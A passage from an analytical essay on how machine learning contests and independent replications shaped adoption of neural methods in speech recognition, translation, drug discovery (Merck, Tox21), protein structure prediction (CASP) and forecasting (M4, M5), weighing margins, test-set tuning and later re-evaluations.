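| English broadcast news | IBM | 50 | 17.5% | 18.8% |

The neural networks made fewer errors than the conventional systems on all five tasks, but the margins varied widely. On broadcast news and YouTube, where the conventional systems adapted to the speaker, the networks made 7% and 9% fewer errors. On the other three tasks, they made 16% to 33% fewer. Stronger baselines probably explain part of this difference, although the tasks also differed in the kind of speech and the amount of data.

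These replications were not fully independent, because the students brought the Toronto recipe with them and the joint paper came from researchers who all favored the method. But each company compared the network with a recognizer that its own engineers had spent years improving. Google and IBM had no reason to make Microsoft's results look good, and they would have gained nothing by adopting a method that failed on their own recordings.

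GPUs also made deep learning faster to test. Vanhoucke recalls that Google's first large experiment took three months on GPUs and reduced word errors by 10%. It would have taken a year on ordinary processors.

Microsoft put a neural recognizer into its audio and video indexing service in June 2012. Knies reports that it made 10% to 20% fewer errors than the best conventional systems and used about 30% less processing time. That August, Vanhoucke (*Speech Recognition and Deep Learning*, 2012) announced that Android phones were using a neural network, with over 20% fewer errors. In June 2014, Maas, Qi and colleagues (*Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*) described such networks as a central component of nearly all state-of-the-art speech recognition systems. Sak, Senior and colleagues (*Google voice search*, 2015) wrote that they had replaced a 30-year-old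 industry standard.

### The wrong part got the credit

The Toronto recipe included an unusual method called pretraining, which trained each layer in turn, without labels, to model the patterns in the layer below. Ordinary training with labels then adjusted all the layers together. The early papers attributed much of the recipe's success to pretraining, and it was a main reason other researchers reconsidered neural networks.

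Later experiments showed that pretraining mattered little when there was plenty of labeled data. On Switchboard it lowered the word error rate by less than one point. Careful choice of the random starting weights gave much of the same benefit with less effort, and Vanhoucke called the pretrained models "essentially irrelevant" by 2013. Researchers had been right to adopt deep networks, but for a while they misjudged which part of the training procedure was responsible for the improvement.

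### How much of a contest was it?

Speech researchers shared data and a scoring measure, as contestants do, but they did not enter their systems at the same time, and no neutral judge ran the comparisons. They scored their own systems on old test sets whose answers were available, so they could have tuned their methods to the test. Companies that would bear the consequences of a wrong result repeated the comparisons on other recordings, which helped guard against this in a different way from a contest.

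Contests still played some part in speech recognition. TIMIT and the Switchboard tests came from the DARPA and NIST evaluations, so when Seide and colleagues reported a word error rate of 18.5%, other researchers knew how to interpret it.

Those evaluations had not caused the change by themselves. A Microsoft Research slide (2013) describes more than ten years without improvement on the NIST evaluations before deep networks. The slide is promotional, but Vanhoucke also describes the leading systems of the late 2000s as extremely complicated, with repeated rounds of recognition and adaptation. He blames this complexity on the success of speaker adaptation and on DARPA's money, and calls the result a "huge barrier to entry". A small group with a promising acoustic model would have struggled to match these systems in a full evaluation. It was easier for the Toronto students to start with TIMIT.

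### Machine translation

Translation researchers did have a regular contest at WMT, a yearly workshop that began in 2006 and gives all teams the same news articles to translate. Most leading systems in 2014 were phrase-based. They divided a sentence into short phrases, looked up likely translations in tables learned from translated texts, and searched for the best combination. A neural translation system instead uses one network to read the whole sentence and produce the translation word by word.

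Translation is harder to score than speech recognition, because a sentence can have many good translations. The usual automatic score, BLEU, measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one, so it can penalize a good translation that uses different words. In *Findings of the 2015 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*, Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2015) considered automatic scores useful during development but insisted that human judgment must back them up. WMT required the teams to supply much of that judgment. In 2016, each team had to rank 300 sets of five translations for every language pair it entered.

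*Montreal Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT'15* (Jean, Firat and colleagues, 2015) describes a neural system entered in WMT that year. Human judges ranked it joint first for English to German, alongside a conventional system from Edinburgh. At another translation workshop a few months later, a neural system from Stanford beat several phrase-based ones on the same language pair by 5.3 BLEU points, a very large margin. The programme of WMT (2016) lists neural entries from several groups. Edinburgh had by then built neural systems too, and entered them in eight translation directions. In seven of these, human judges placed them first or joint first among systems trained only on the supplied data.

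Google switched soon afterwards, introducing neural translation for Chinese to English in September 2016 and for eight language pairs in November. In Google's own test, people compared translations from its neural and phrase-based systems, and the neural system made 60% fewer errors on average, though the sentences were simple and isolated. Google also reported scores on WMT's 2014 test sets.

The 2016 WMT results appeared only weeks before Google first launched neural translation, too late to have persuaded the company to start the project. Google researchers, including Ilya Sutskever of the AlexNet team, had already published neural translation results on a WMT test set in 2014. WMT may have had more influence on academic groups such as Edinburgh's, which could see a rival method do well under the same rules and human judges. Human judgment also mattered more in translation than in speech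 recognition, where few people would dispute a count of wrong words.

The two cases show that a field can change its methods without a direct competition if outsiders accept the test, the improvement is large, and other groups can repeat it. They count against a general version of Dahl and colleagues' third premise, that contests supply evidence papers cannot. A paper on Switchboard supplied such evidence, and companies checked it on their own recordings. A contest is more valuable when researchers distrust the score or the baselines, or when checking a result takes more than a summer's work by one student.

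## Drug discovery: the Merck and Tox21 contests

Neural networks won two public contests in drug discovery, in 2012 and 2014, but chemists adopted them more slowly than vision researchers had. The drug company Merck sponsored the first contest, and a team led by George Dahl won it within weeks of AlexNet's victory. Dahl was the student who had taken neural speech recognition from Toronto to Microsoft.

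### Predicting what a molecule will do

A drug has to act on its target, usually a protein, without poisoning the patient or breaking down too quickly. Companies measure these properties with laboratory tests called assays. They cannot run every assay on every compound, so they also predict the results from each compound's chemical structure. Chemists call these predictions QSAR, for quantitative structure–activity relationships.

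*Multi-task Neural Networks for QSAR Predictions* (Dahl, Jaitly and Salakhutdinov, 2014) describes how researchers collect compounds with known assay results, turn each compound's structure into a list of numbers called descriptors, and fit a model that predicts the results from the descriptors. A typical descriptor at Merck counted how often two particular kinds of atom occur a given number of bonds apart. A single dataset could have thousands of descriptors.

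The predictions mainly help chemists decide which compounds to test first, so a rough model can still be useful. The model also has to be easy to maintain. Ma, Sheridan and colleagues explain in *Deep Neural Nets as a Method for Quantitative Structure−Activity Relationships* (2015) that Merck kept dozens of models and updated them about once a month. Ideally, a method would build a model from 300,000 molecules within a day, without manual adjustment.

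The standard method was the random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a random sample of the compounds. It was accurate and needed little tuning. Chemists, like speech researchers, had already tried neural networks and given them up. The networks were widely used in chemistry in the 1990s, but they were slow, overfitted easily and could handle only a small number of descriptors. Random forests and support vector machines replaced them in the early 2000s.

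### Merck's contest

Merck ran its contest on Kaggle, with $40,000 in prize money. It supplied 15 datasets from its own research, each with about 2,000 to 50,000 molecules. Contestants received the descriptors and assay results for the training molecules, but only the descriptors for the test molecules. Merck disguised the descriptors' names to keep anyone from identifying its secret compounds. This must also have made it hard for contestants to use knowledge of chemistry.

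Merck split each dataset by time. The 75% of molecules that its laboratories had tested first became the training set, and the remaining 25% became the test set. A random split would have made the test easier, because chemists often make many slight variations of one molecule, and near-copies would have appeared in both sets. Merck's researchers had found that a split by time gave a better estimate of how well a model would perform on new compounds.

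The score was the average over the datasets of R², here the square of the correlation between predicted and measured activity:

score = (1/15) × Σₖ rₖ²

where rₖ is the correlation on the test set of dataset k. A perfect score is 1. Correlation ignores scale, so a model that predicted exactly twice every true value would also score 1. That is acceptable when the aim is to rank compounds.

Dahl's team scored 0.49, compared with 0.42 for Merck's random forest. Ma and colleagues, most of whom worked at Merck, wrote that in ten years they had seldom seen any method consistently beat random forests by so much. Kaggle advertised the result in a case study, *Merck achieves 17% predictive improvement in drug discovery with Kaggle*. Goh, Hodas and Vishnu (2017) point out in *Deep Learning for Computational Chemistry* that Dahl's team had no trained computational chemist.

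The lead over the other contestants was much smaller. Goh and colleagues give the winning score as 0.494 and the best score without a deep network as 0.488, so another entry had improved on Merck's method by almost as much. The winning entry also combined its deep networks with two other methods. The contest was therefore good evidence that Merck could improve on its random forest, but weak evidence that it needed neural networks to do so. In the ImageNet contest, by contrast, no other method had come close to AlexNet.

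### Merck tests the networks on their own

Ma and colleagues, with Dahl as a co-author, then tested deep networks without the other methods. They wanted to know whether one fixed set of hyperparameters would work for every dataset, because Merck could not tune dozens of models by hand each month. They trained at least 71 networks with different settings on each dataset, then chose one set to recommend. With these settings, the networks beat the random forest on 13 of the 15 contest datasets. The table gives the four largest gains, the smallest gain and the two losses.

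| What the assay measured | Random forest R² | Neural network R² |
|---|---|---|
| Binding to proteins in human blood plasma | 0.420 | 0.598 |
| Blocking of the orexin 1 receptor | 0.501 | 0.657 |
| Blocking of thrombin, a clotting enzyme | 0.222 | 0.375 |
| Preference for oily over watery surroundings | 0.685 | 0.822 |
| Blocking of HIV protease | 0.530 | 0.543 |
| Gradual blocking of a liver enzyme | 0.381 | 0.350 |
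| Blocking of DPP4, a diabetes target | 0.232 | 0.194 |
| Mean of all 15 datasets | 0.423 | 0.496 |

Ma and colleagues had developed the settings on these same test sets, which would tend to inflate the networks' scores, so they repeated the comparison on 15 other Merck datasets. The networks again won on 13, and the mean R² rose from 0.361 to 0.411, a gain of 0.050 compared with 0.073 before. Some of the earlier gain may have come from choosing the settings on the test data, though they also trained the new networks on one dataset at a time instead of on all 15 together.

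The networks performed fairly well even with poorly chosen settings. Ma and colleagues took the worst result for each dataset from a first group of more than 50 settings, and the average was 0.412, slightly below the random forest's. The computer they used cost about $4,000.

Depth mattered less than the contest publicity suggested. A network with a single hidden layer of 12 units, about the size chemists had used in the 1990s, matched the random forest on average. Ma and colleagues credit two changes since the 1990s, the network's ability to take in thousands of descriptors at once and the use of dropout to prevent overfitting. Pretraining, which had received much of the early credit in speech recognition, lowered the mean R² by 0.019, although their software allowed it only with an older kind of unit. They kept the learning rate and momentum at default values, so the study is not evidence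 about which optimizer is best.

### Doubts among chemists

Goh and colleagues report that some practitioners were skeptical of the Merck results, and they cite a December 2012 blog post by Derek Lowe, a drug discovery chemist. They say the common concerns were that the sample was small and that the gain in accuracy was too modest to justify a more complicated model.

Chemists wanted more than accuracy. According to the 2014 paper by Dahl and colleagues, they often preferred methods that showed which descriptors a prediction relied on, so they could judge whether these made sense, and that gave some idea of how uncertain the prediction was. A deep network did neither easily. Training one network on all 15 datasets at once helped with most of the smaller datasets, even though 85% of the molecules appeared in only one dataset. Ma and colleagues could not fully explain the benefit and conceded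 that it would not be obvious to chemists.

Some supporters of deep learning also thought the contest was too small. In a paper with Johnson & Johnson, Sepp Hochreiter's group at Johannes Kepler University Linz wrote that the win had attracted the attention of large drug companies, but called the dataset unrealistically small.

Several companies later ran or joined larger comparisons, including one on which Hochreiter's group worked with researchers at Janssen and Bayer. In *Large-scale comparison of machine learning methods for drug target prediction on ChEMBL*, Mayr, Klambauer and colleagues (2018) aimed to determine whether deep learning could outperform existing methods in drug discovery. They considered earlier evidence inconclusive, partly because researchers can try so many network designs and report the best. In their comparison, deep learning significantly outperformed all the competing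 methods.

### The Tox21 challenge

Hochreiter's group had meanwhile won a second contest, run by Tox21, a US government program that tests chemicals for toxic effects. In 2014 the program invited teams to predict the results of 12 of its assays. *Measuring AI Progress in Drug Discovery* (Ebner, Bartmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that there were 12,060 training samples, many of them repeated compounds, and 647 test samples. About a third of the assay results were missing. The test was hard because many test molecules had no close relative in the training set and because different laboratories had measured the two sets.

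The organizers judged each model by its AUC, averaged over the 12 assays. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen active molecule than to a randomly chosen inactive one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

The Linz entry, DeepTox, combined many deep networks and scored 0.846. The runner-up also used neural networks and scored 0.838, and a system built from decision trees came third with 0.824. The organizers also named a winner for each assay. According to *Structure–activity relationship-based chemical classification of highly imbalanced Tox21 datasets*, DeepTox won six, teams using tree-based methods won four, and the runner-up won two.

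Ebner and colleagues call this the "ImageNet moment" of drug discovery, but the margin was much smaller than AlexNet's. DeepTox fell 0.154 short of a perfect score and the tree-based system 0.176, so DeepTox's shortfall was about one-eighth smaller. AlexNet had made over a third fewer errors than its nearest rival. Ebner and colleagues also stress that DeepTox predicted one effect, damage to mitochondria, almost as well as a laboratory test. However, the runner-up won that assay, and an ordinary random forest has since slightly outscored DeepTox on it.

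### A 2014 winner still in first place

For years nobody could tell whether newer methods had overtaken DeepTox, because later benchmarks had changed the data and papers that reported a score "on Tox21" had often used different tests. MoleculeNet, a widely used collection of chemistry datasets, dropped the original test molecules and made new test sets from the original training set. Therapeutics Data Commons, another collection, appears to count molecules with missing results as inactive.

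Ebner and colleagues rebuilt the Tox21 contest with its original data, test set and scoring metric. They used DeepTox's published result and ran the other methods themselves.

| Method | Type | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| DeepTox (2014 winner) | many neural networks, descriptors | 0.846 |
| Self-normalizing network (2017) | one neural network, descriptors | 0.844 |
| Random forest | decision trees, descriptors | 0.829 |
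| XGBoost | decision trees, descriptors | 0.823 |
| Chemprop | graph network, plus descriptors | 0.815 |
| Graph isomorphism network | graph network | 0.811 |
| TabPFN | pretrained network for tables, descriptors | 0.807 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | language model, no training on the task | 0.703 |

DeepTox still ranks first in the journal version by Ebner, Bartmann and colleagues (2026), which also includes the first outside entries. *ToxLens* (2026), another graph method, reached 0.82 on the same test.

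The two graph networks are the closest counterpart to AlexNet because they learn their own description of a molecule from its atoms and bonds. On Tox21, however, both scored below a random forest that used descriptors designed by chemists.

The 2017 neural network is ahead of the random forest by 0.015 on average, but this lead comes entirely from two assays on the androgen receptor. On the other ten assays, the random forest is slightly better on average. The test sets for the two androgen receptor assays contain only about 12 and 8 active molecules, so a few unusual molecules could reverse the overall order.

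DeepTox's win has lasted, but this may be due as much to the test as to the method. If errors in the laboratory measurements limit how well any model can score, methods of quite different quality will get similar scores. Ebner and colleagues conclude only that it is unclear how much toxicity prediction has improved in a decade. They have an interest in DeepTox's reputation because they work at the institute that produced it, but they have published the data and their models so that others can check the comparison.

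### Two audiences

Machine learning researchers accepted the Merck result almost at once. In December 2012 an invited talk at NIPS, one of their main conferences, presented the winning entry under the title *Dropout*. Jeremy Howard of Kaggle featured it in a talk where he called deep learning the decade's biggest breakthrough in data science, as BigDATAwire reported in *Data Athletes and Performance Enhancing Algorithms* (2013). The result interested this audience because first place was enough to show that general-purpose methods, used by computer scientists, could beat a drug company at its own task.

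A chemist at a drug company had to decide whether to replace a reliable method that needed little computation. The ranking did not show how much tuning the winner needed or whether it would work on later data, so Merck had to find that out itself. Neither contest measured whether raising R² from 0.42 to 0.49 would save much laboratory work.

Goh and colleagues suggest that deep learning changed chemistry less than computer vision because chemical data are scarce and expensive, and because chemists already had good descriptors based on physical laws, which left less for a network to add.

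Ebner and colleagues write that most major drug companies now use deep learning in their research, and they credit the Tox21 challenge with speeding up its adoption. But free software and cheap GPUs spread during the same years, and deep learning was succeeding in many other fields, so it is hard to say how much the contest contributed. In the 2026 version of their paper, they also concede that learned descriptions did not replace hand-designed descriptors on a large scale.

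Dahl later became a research scientist at Google and the first author of the AlgoPerf paper, so one of the people making its argument from precedent had won such a contest. His Merck win only partly supports that argument. It got the attention of Merck's researchers, but they recommended the method only after testing it themselves on 15 more datasets.

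## Protein structure prediction: the CASP experiments

Since 1994, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, or CASP, has tested computer predictions of protein shapes every two years. DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, won the 2018 and 2020 rounds with neural networks. Its results in 2020 were so accurate that the organizers considered the problem solved for single proteins. CASP's answers are also harder to obtain in advance than those in the ImageNet or Merck contests were, because contestants predict structures that nobody has published yet.

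A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can read the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, quickly and cheaply, but measuring the shape can take years. CASP contestants receive the sequence and predict where the atoms are in the folded protein.

### Predicting structures that nobody has published

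The organizers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures they are about to determine or have determined but not yet published, and give contestants only the sequences. In 2020, research teams usually had three weeks to return a prediction, and automatic servers had 72 hours. The laboratories must hold back papers, preprints and database entries until the predictions are in.

*Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019), the organizers' overview of the 2018 round, describes the experiment as double blind. Contestants cannot see the measured structures, and the assessors do not know whose predictions they are scoring. The assessors come from outside the organizing team, and under the rules in CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein* (2026), they cannot compete in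 the part they assess.

Each CASP round uses new proteins whose structures were in no database when developers trained their programs, so the programs cannot have memorized them. This protection has become more important as AI models train on more public data. *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* (Ouyang, December 2026) describes a benchmark in which general-purpose AI models beat the best automatic methods of the early CASP rounds under the same conditions. The structures from those rounds have been public for decades, so the models may have remembered them. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng (2026) found that AI coding agents predicted structures reasonably well when they could search sequence and structure databases, but much less accurately when they could not.

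New proteins are scarce, however. The 2020 assessors had 96 structures or parts of structures to score, compared with ImageNet's 100,000 test pictures. The proteins also differ from round to round, so the organizers must check whether scores rose only because the targets were easier. They found almost no difference in average difficulty among the hardest targets of 2014, 2016 and 2018.

CASP is less independent in its funding. A forum user, boboviz (2025), relayed a STAT news report that Google DeepMind had agreed to a one-time gift that would support the contest for about 12 months. A contestant's money could influence which tasks the organizers choose, though the gift would not let DeepMind see the answers.

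### The GDT score

CASP's main score, the global distance test or GDT, compares the predicted and measured positions of one carbon atom in each amino acid. A computer lays one structure over the other and measures the distances in ångströms (one ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter). *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* gives the formula as

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where Pₙ is the percentage of amino acids that lie within n ångströms of their measured positions. Suppose that a protein has 100 amino acids and that a prediction places 60 of them within 1 ångström, 80 within 2, 92 within 4 and all 100 within 8. Its GDT is (60 + 80 + 92 + 100) / 4 = 83. Because the formula uses four distances, a prediction gets some credit for a roughly correct shape and more for a precise one.

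A random structure usually scores between 20 and 30. Above about 50, the overall fold is generally right, and above about 75, many atomic details are also right. Laboratory measurements contain errors, so the organizers expected even an excellent method to reach only about 90.

### Slow progress, then AlphaFold

Contestants had long done fairly well on proteins with a close relative of known structure to use as a template. Their accuracy was much lower on proteins without one. Accuracy on these proteins improved quickly from a very low start in the first few rounds, then hardly at all for about ten years.

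One approach was to predict which amino acids touch each other in the folded protein. When a mutation changes one of a touching pair, a mutation in the other often compensates. Pairs that change together across many related proteins are therefore probably close to each other. From 2000 to 2014, only about 20% of the best programs' most confident contact predictions were correct. Better statistical methods raised this to 47% in 2016. In 2018, convolutional networks, which treated the table of all pairs as an image, reached 70%, and several groups did about equally well.

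DeepMind's first entry, AlphaFold, predicted distances as well as contacts. For each pair of amino acids, its network estimated the probability of each range of distances. The program combined these estimates into a formula whose value was lowest for the most probable shape, then used gradient descent to find that shape. AlphaFold was the most accurate entry in the 2018 round. The best predictions that year typically scored above 60, even for the hardest targets.

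In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi (2018) gives a losing contestant's view of the result. He estimates that the runner-up, Yang Zhang's group, improved on the previous round by about the amount expected from recent history, and that AlphaFold improved by twice that amount. Researchers at the conference asked one another "What just happened?" He writes that many academics were relieved to learn that DeepMind's ideas were close to their own, and that some then played down its contribution.

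These researchers were already adopting deep learning without a contest to persuade them. Jinbo Xu's group had used deep networks to predict contacts before the 2016 round, and it published a method for predicting distances weeks before the 2018 results. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, by contrast, the winner used a kind of method that most of the field had rejected. Researchers learned from the 2018 contest how much further deep learning could go.

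AlQuraishi's account also suggests a drawback of competition. Xu's predictions were more informative, but Xu used a simple program to turn them into a structure, while Zhang had an elaborate folding program but used only contacts. The two groups worked separately and largely in secret, so nobody combined their strengths before DeepMind achieved a similar effect by itself.

### AlphaFold 2 in the 2020 round

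DeepMind replaced almost the whole system for 2020. AlphaFold 2 took in the protein's sequence, the sequences of related proteins and any useful templates. It used attention, a technique in which a network learns which parts of its input to combine, and produced the positions of the atoms directly. It refined this prediction by feeding it back through the network several times, and estimated the prediction's error for each amino acid.

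*Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median GDT of 92.4 over 92 protein domains, parts of a protein that fold more or less independently. The best of the five predictions allowed scored above 90 for 58 domains and above 70 for 87. These figures come from DeepMind, but the organizers' overview, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), supports them. About two-thirds of the 96 targets had a best score above 90, and another group beat AlphaFold 2 on only four. The trend line for the best predictions fell only from about 95 for the easiest targets to about 85 for the hardest.

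The assessors ranked the groups by z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a prediction lies above the average for its target. AlphaFold 2's z-scores added up to 244.0 and the next group's to 90.8. This was a very large lead, but z-scores depend on how the other entries did, so it does not mean that AlphaFold 2's predictions were 2.7 times as accurate.

The organizers introduced the trend line with the word "Astonishingly". The assessors Lupas, Pereira and Hartmann (2020) wrote on a slide in *High Accuracy Assessment in CASP14* that "high accuracy" had "gained a new meaning". Earlier assessors had reserved that category for easier targets, but now every target qualified.

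Structural biologists also had evidence independent of the score. Some laboratories had supplied proteins whose X-ray data they could not interpret, and they solved the structures of three of them by starting from the CASP predictions. One prediction helped a laboratory find a mistake in its own structure. For one target measured by nuclear magnetic resonance, the best predictions fitted the raw measurements better than the laboratory's structure did.

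Some researchers objected to calling the problem solved, because AlphaFold 2 relied on related sequences, which a folding protein does not have, and did not describe how the chain folds. The organizers answered that accuracy on the hardest targets had not fallen when there were fewer related sequences. In a larger sample, however, DeepMind found that accuracy fell when there were fewer than about 30 related sequences. The second objection concerns the folding process, which CASP does not test.

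CASP scores only the submitted structures, so contestants can change their methods during a round. DeepMind's researchers intervened manually for a few targets. One was an RNA polymerase of 2,180 amino acids, which the organizers had also released in nine separate parts. The original system averaged 67.4 when it predicted the parts separately. The researchers found a way to combine predictions of the parts and the whole, and submitted structures that averaged 85.4. They then retrained the network on longer stretches of protein. The new version, which they used for the later targets, scored 86.5 without manual intervention. This was legitimate, and the answers stayed secret, but part of the result came from the team's work during the round rather than from a fixed program. A contest between training algorithms has to be stricter, because its purpose is to compare procedures that other people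 can run.

Another result from 2020 shows that even a blind contest can mislead. CASP also tests programs that pick the best structure from many predictions, and the leading programs typically chose one within about 10 GDT points of the best available. That year the contestants worked together on ten coronavirus proteins of unknown structure. When laboratories later solved two of them, AlphaFold's predictions were by far the most accurate. Only one selection program had ranked an AlphaFold structure first, and only for one protein. The organizers suspect that many programs favored predictions that resembled the others, which worked until one group was far ahead. They concluded that CASP should reconsider how it assesses these programs.

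### The contest and the release of the tools

Most biologists could not use AlphaFold 2 when it won. At the conference in late 2020, DeepMind described its method in less detail than CASP expects, and the organizers could not force it to release code. The delay caused controversy. In 2021 DeepMind published the full method, released much of the code and, with the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, opened a database of predicted structures. The database is free to use and has since grown to some 200 million proteins (Moran, 2026, *For decades, working out the shape of a single protein could cost*).

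DeepMind's two wins make it possible to partly separate the effects. After the 2018 win, DeepMind released no code and published the details only months later. Even so, by 2020 other groups had overtaken the first AlphaFold, and automatic servers, some of them public, had roughly caught up with it. Pereira, Simpkin and colleagues (2021), in *High-accuracy protein structure prediction in CASP14*, see this as an example of what community benchmarking contributes. Within months of the 2020 win, David Baker's group at the University of Washington reported accuracy similar to AlphaFold 2's and offered a server. A contest result and an outline of the method were thus enough for specialists to build their own versions.

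CASP gave biologists a reason to believe AlphaFold's predictions, but the release of the code and the database made adoption possible outside a few specialist groups. A biologist who studied one enzyme could use them without building a neural network, and the error estimates showed which parts of a structure to trust. If DeepMind had kept the program to itself, biologists would have had to wait for Baker's group or another rival. The release also changed the contest. Nature's *After AlphaFold* quotes Zhang as saying at the 2022 round that "Everyone is using AlphaFold".

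CASP's history is good evidence that a blind contest can reliably measure a large improvement, but it gives less support to Dahl and colleagues' claim that contests change practice. A new optimizer would be easier to adopt than AlphaFold 2 was, since its code is often short and anyone who trains networks can try it. The difficulty is knowing whether it is better. CASP could determine which prediction methods were better only because laboratories independently determined each protein's structure.

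### The later rounds

In 2022, methods built around AlphaFold 2 greatly improved predictions of complexes, in which several proteins fit together. The organizers also included RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, for the first time that year. Laboratories have measured far fewer RNA structures than protein structures. Older methods, which relied more on physical modeling and expert judgment, matched the measured RNA structures better than deep learning did.

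By 2024, single proteins were nearly too easy to be a useful test. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that at least one entrant predicted the correct fold for every target. Complexes were harder. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, more than 30% of the targets were highly challenging, especially antibodies bound to the molecules they recognize, and each group got only about a quarter of these right. Most groups used a version of AlphaFold, but the best ones clearly beat its standard settings by preparing the input more carefully, generating very many structures and choosing among them. Groups with the same network could therefore get quite different results, much as groups with the same optimizer can if they tune it differently.

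According to CASP, deep learning methods were still usually no better than older ones at predicting RNA structures in 2024 and in a later Kaggle contest, and both failed badly when no related structure was known. In *RNA Puzzles*, a set of slides on another blind contest, Miao (2026) likewise judges AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's 2024 model, "not much better" on RNA.

CASP's organizers describe the overall results of 2024 as a possible plateau, and they designed the 2026 round around the remaining weaknesses. They asked laboratories for proteins that AlphaFold 3 could not model well. This keeps the contest useful but makes the targets harder, so a lower average score in 2026 would not mean that methods had become worse.

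The 2026 conference opened in Rome on November 30. Mao and Yang (2026) write in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place for single proteins, for complexes overall and for immune complexes, the category that includes antibodies. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs and selects from their results. The report relies on the winning team's account and gives rankings without scores, so it doesn't show whether antibody predictions have become accurate or the team was only the best of a weak field.

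## Forecasting and film ratings: contests that did not lead to adoption

A history covering only neural networks' famous wins would make contests look more persuasive than they are. In the M4 forecasting contest of 2018, machine learning methods mostly lost to simple statistical methods. A team won the million-dollar Netflix Prize in 2009 with a program that Netflix never put into service.

### M4: simple statistics beat machine learning

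Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues have run forecasting contests since 1982. Contestants receive the past values of many time series, such as a product's monthly sales, and predict the next values, which the organizers hold back. In the first three contests, simple methods did about as well as sophisticated ones.

The fourth, M4, ran from January to May 2018, with 100,000 series and €27,000 in prizes, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page. The usual statistical method was exponential smoothing, which keeps a running estimate of a series' level:

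new level = α × latest value + (1 − α) × old level

When α is 0.3, an old level of 100 and a latest value of 120 give a new level of 106. The forecaster fits α to each series separately. Fuller versions of the method add a trend and a seasonal pattern.

One of M4's two error measures was a percentage error called sMAPE. For H predicted values,

sMAPE = (200 / H) × Σ |y − ŷ| / (|y| + |ŷ|)

where y is the true value and ŷ the forecast. A forecast of 110 for a true value of 100 has an error of about 9.5%. To rank the entries, the organizers divided each of the two measures by that of a naive forecast, which repeats the last value with a seasonal adjustment, and averaged the two ratios. The naive forecast therefore scores 1, and lower is better. Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues (2019), in *N-BEATS*, list the best result of each kind:

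| Method | sMAPE | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Best pure machine learning entry | 12.894% | 0.915 |
| Best purely statistical entry | 11.986% | 0.861 |
| Second place: mostly statistical methods, with weights chosen by machine learning | 11.720% | 0.838 |
| Winner: exponential smoothing with a neural network | 11.374% | 0.821 |
| N-BEATS, a pure neural network (after the contest) | 11.135% | 0.795 |

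The organizers also entered a benchmark that averaged three versions of exponential smoothing. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018) report in *The M4 Competition* that none of the six pure machine learning entries beat it, and only one beat the naive forecast. The six finished between 23rd and 57th out of 60. The benchmark's error was about 12.5%, and the winner's was almost 10% lower than that. The best pure machine learning entry was only slightly worse than the benchmark, but the other five were much worse.

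Deep learning had already transformed computer vision and speech recognition by 2018, but its reputation did not help it in the M4 forecasting contest. The M4 result makes neural networks' wins in other contests more informative, because it shows that they can lose when the answers are hidden.

### Why a hybrid won

Slawek Smyl of Uber won M4. In *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks* (Smyl, 2020), he explains why the contest was difficult for ordinary networks. Many of the series were short, so a network had to learn from a large number of them at once. But the series differed greatly in scale, and inputs with small values have little effect on a network's training. The organizers also gave no dates, so the data did not show whether a value came from December or June.

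Smyl gave each series its own exponential smoothing formula to track its level and seasonal pattern. His program divided the recent values by both, which left numbers close to 1, and fed their logarithms into a recurrent network, a kind that reads a sequence step by step and carries information forward. It then reversed the scaling:

forecast = exp(network output) × level × seasonal factor

All the series in a group shared the network's weights, but each had its own smoothing settings. Stochastic gradient descent adjusted the weights and the settings together, so the program learned to prepare the data in whatever way made the forecasts most accurate. Smyl's final entry averaged the forecasts of many such models.

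Makridakis and colleagues took the result as a sign that forecasting would improve through hybrids and combinations. Oreshkin and colleagues disagreed and built N-BEATS, a network with no parts designed specifically for forecasting. The median forecast of 180 such networks had a lower error than Smyl's hybrid. This was weaker evidence than a win in the contest, because the organizers had already released the M4 answers in July 2018. But it suggests that M4 had shown only that six particular entries were weak, and that a better network could have won.

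### M5: decision trees take the lead

Brundage (2019), in *The M4 Forecasting Competition*, called M4 a huge success but said it differed from the forecasting problems he had worked on at Google. Other commentators asked for related series and outside information such as prices. The organizers provided both in M5, which ran on Kaggle from March to June 2020. Teams had to predict 28 days of sales for 3,049 Walmart products in ten stores. Totals by store, state and type of product brought the number of series to 42,840.

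YeonJun Im, an undergraduate in South Korea, won with gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. He trained 220 models with LightGBM and averaged six for each series. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, report that his error was 22.4% lower than that of exponential smoothing, the most accurate of the 24 benchmarks. The second-place entry also used LightGBM but adjusted its forecasts with N-BEATS to capture the trend, and its error was 21.3% lower than the benchmark's. Third place went to an average of 43 neural networks, with an error 20.2% lower.

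Neural networks were therefore competitive by 2020, but they were not the method most contestants chose. The organizers obtained descriptions of only 17 of the top 50 methods. Almost all of the 17 relied on LightGBM, and none was Smyl's hybrid. Winning M4 had not made the hybrid the standard method even among contestants, though M5's data were very different. LightGBM was fast, had few settings to tune, and could easily use prices, promotions and holidays.

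Only 415 of the 5,507 teams, or 7.5%, beat the exponential smoothing benchmark. This figure makes the benchmark look somewhat harder to beat than it was, since more than half the teams submitted nothing in the final phase.

### What a better forecast was worth

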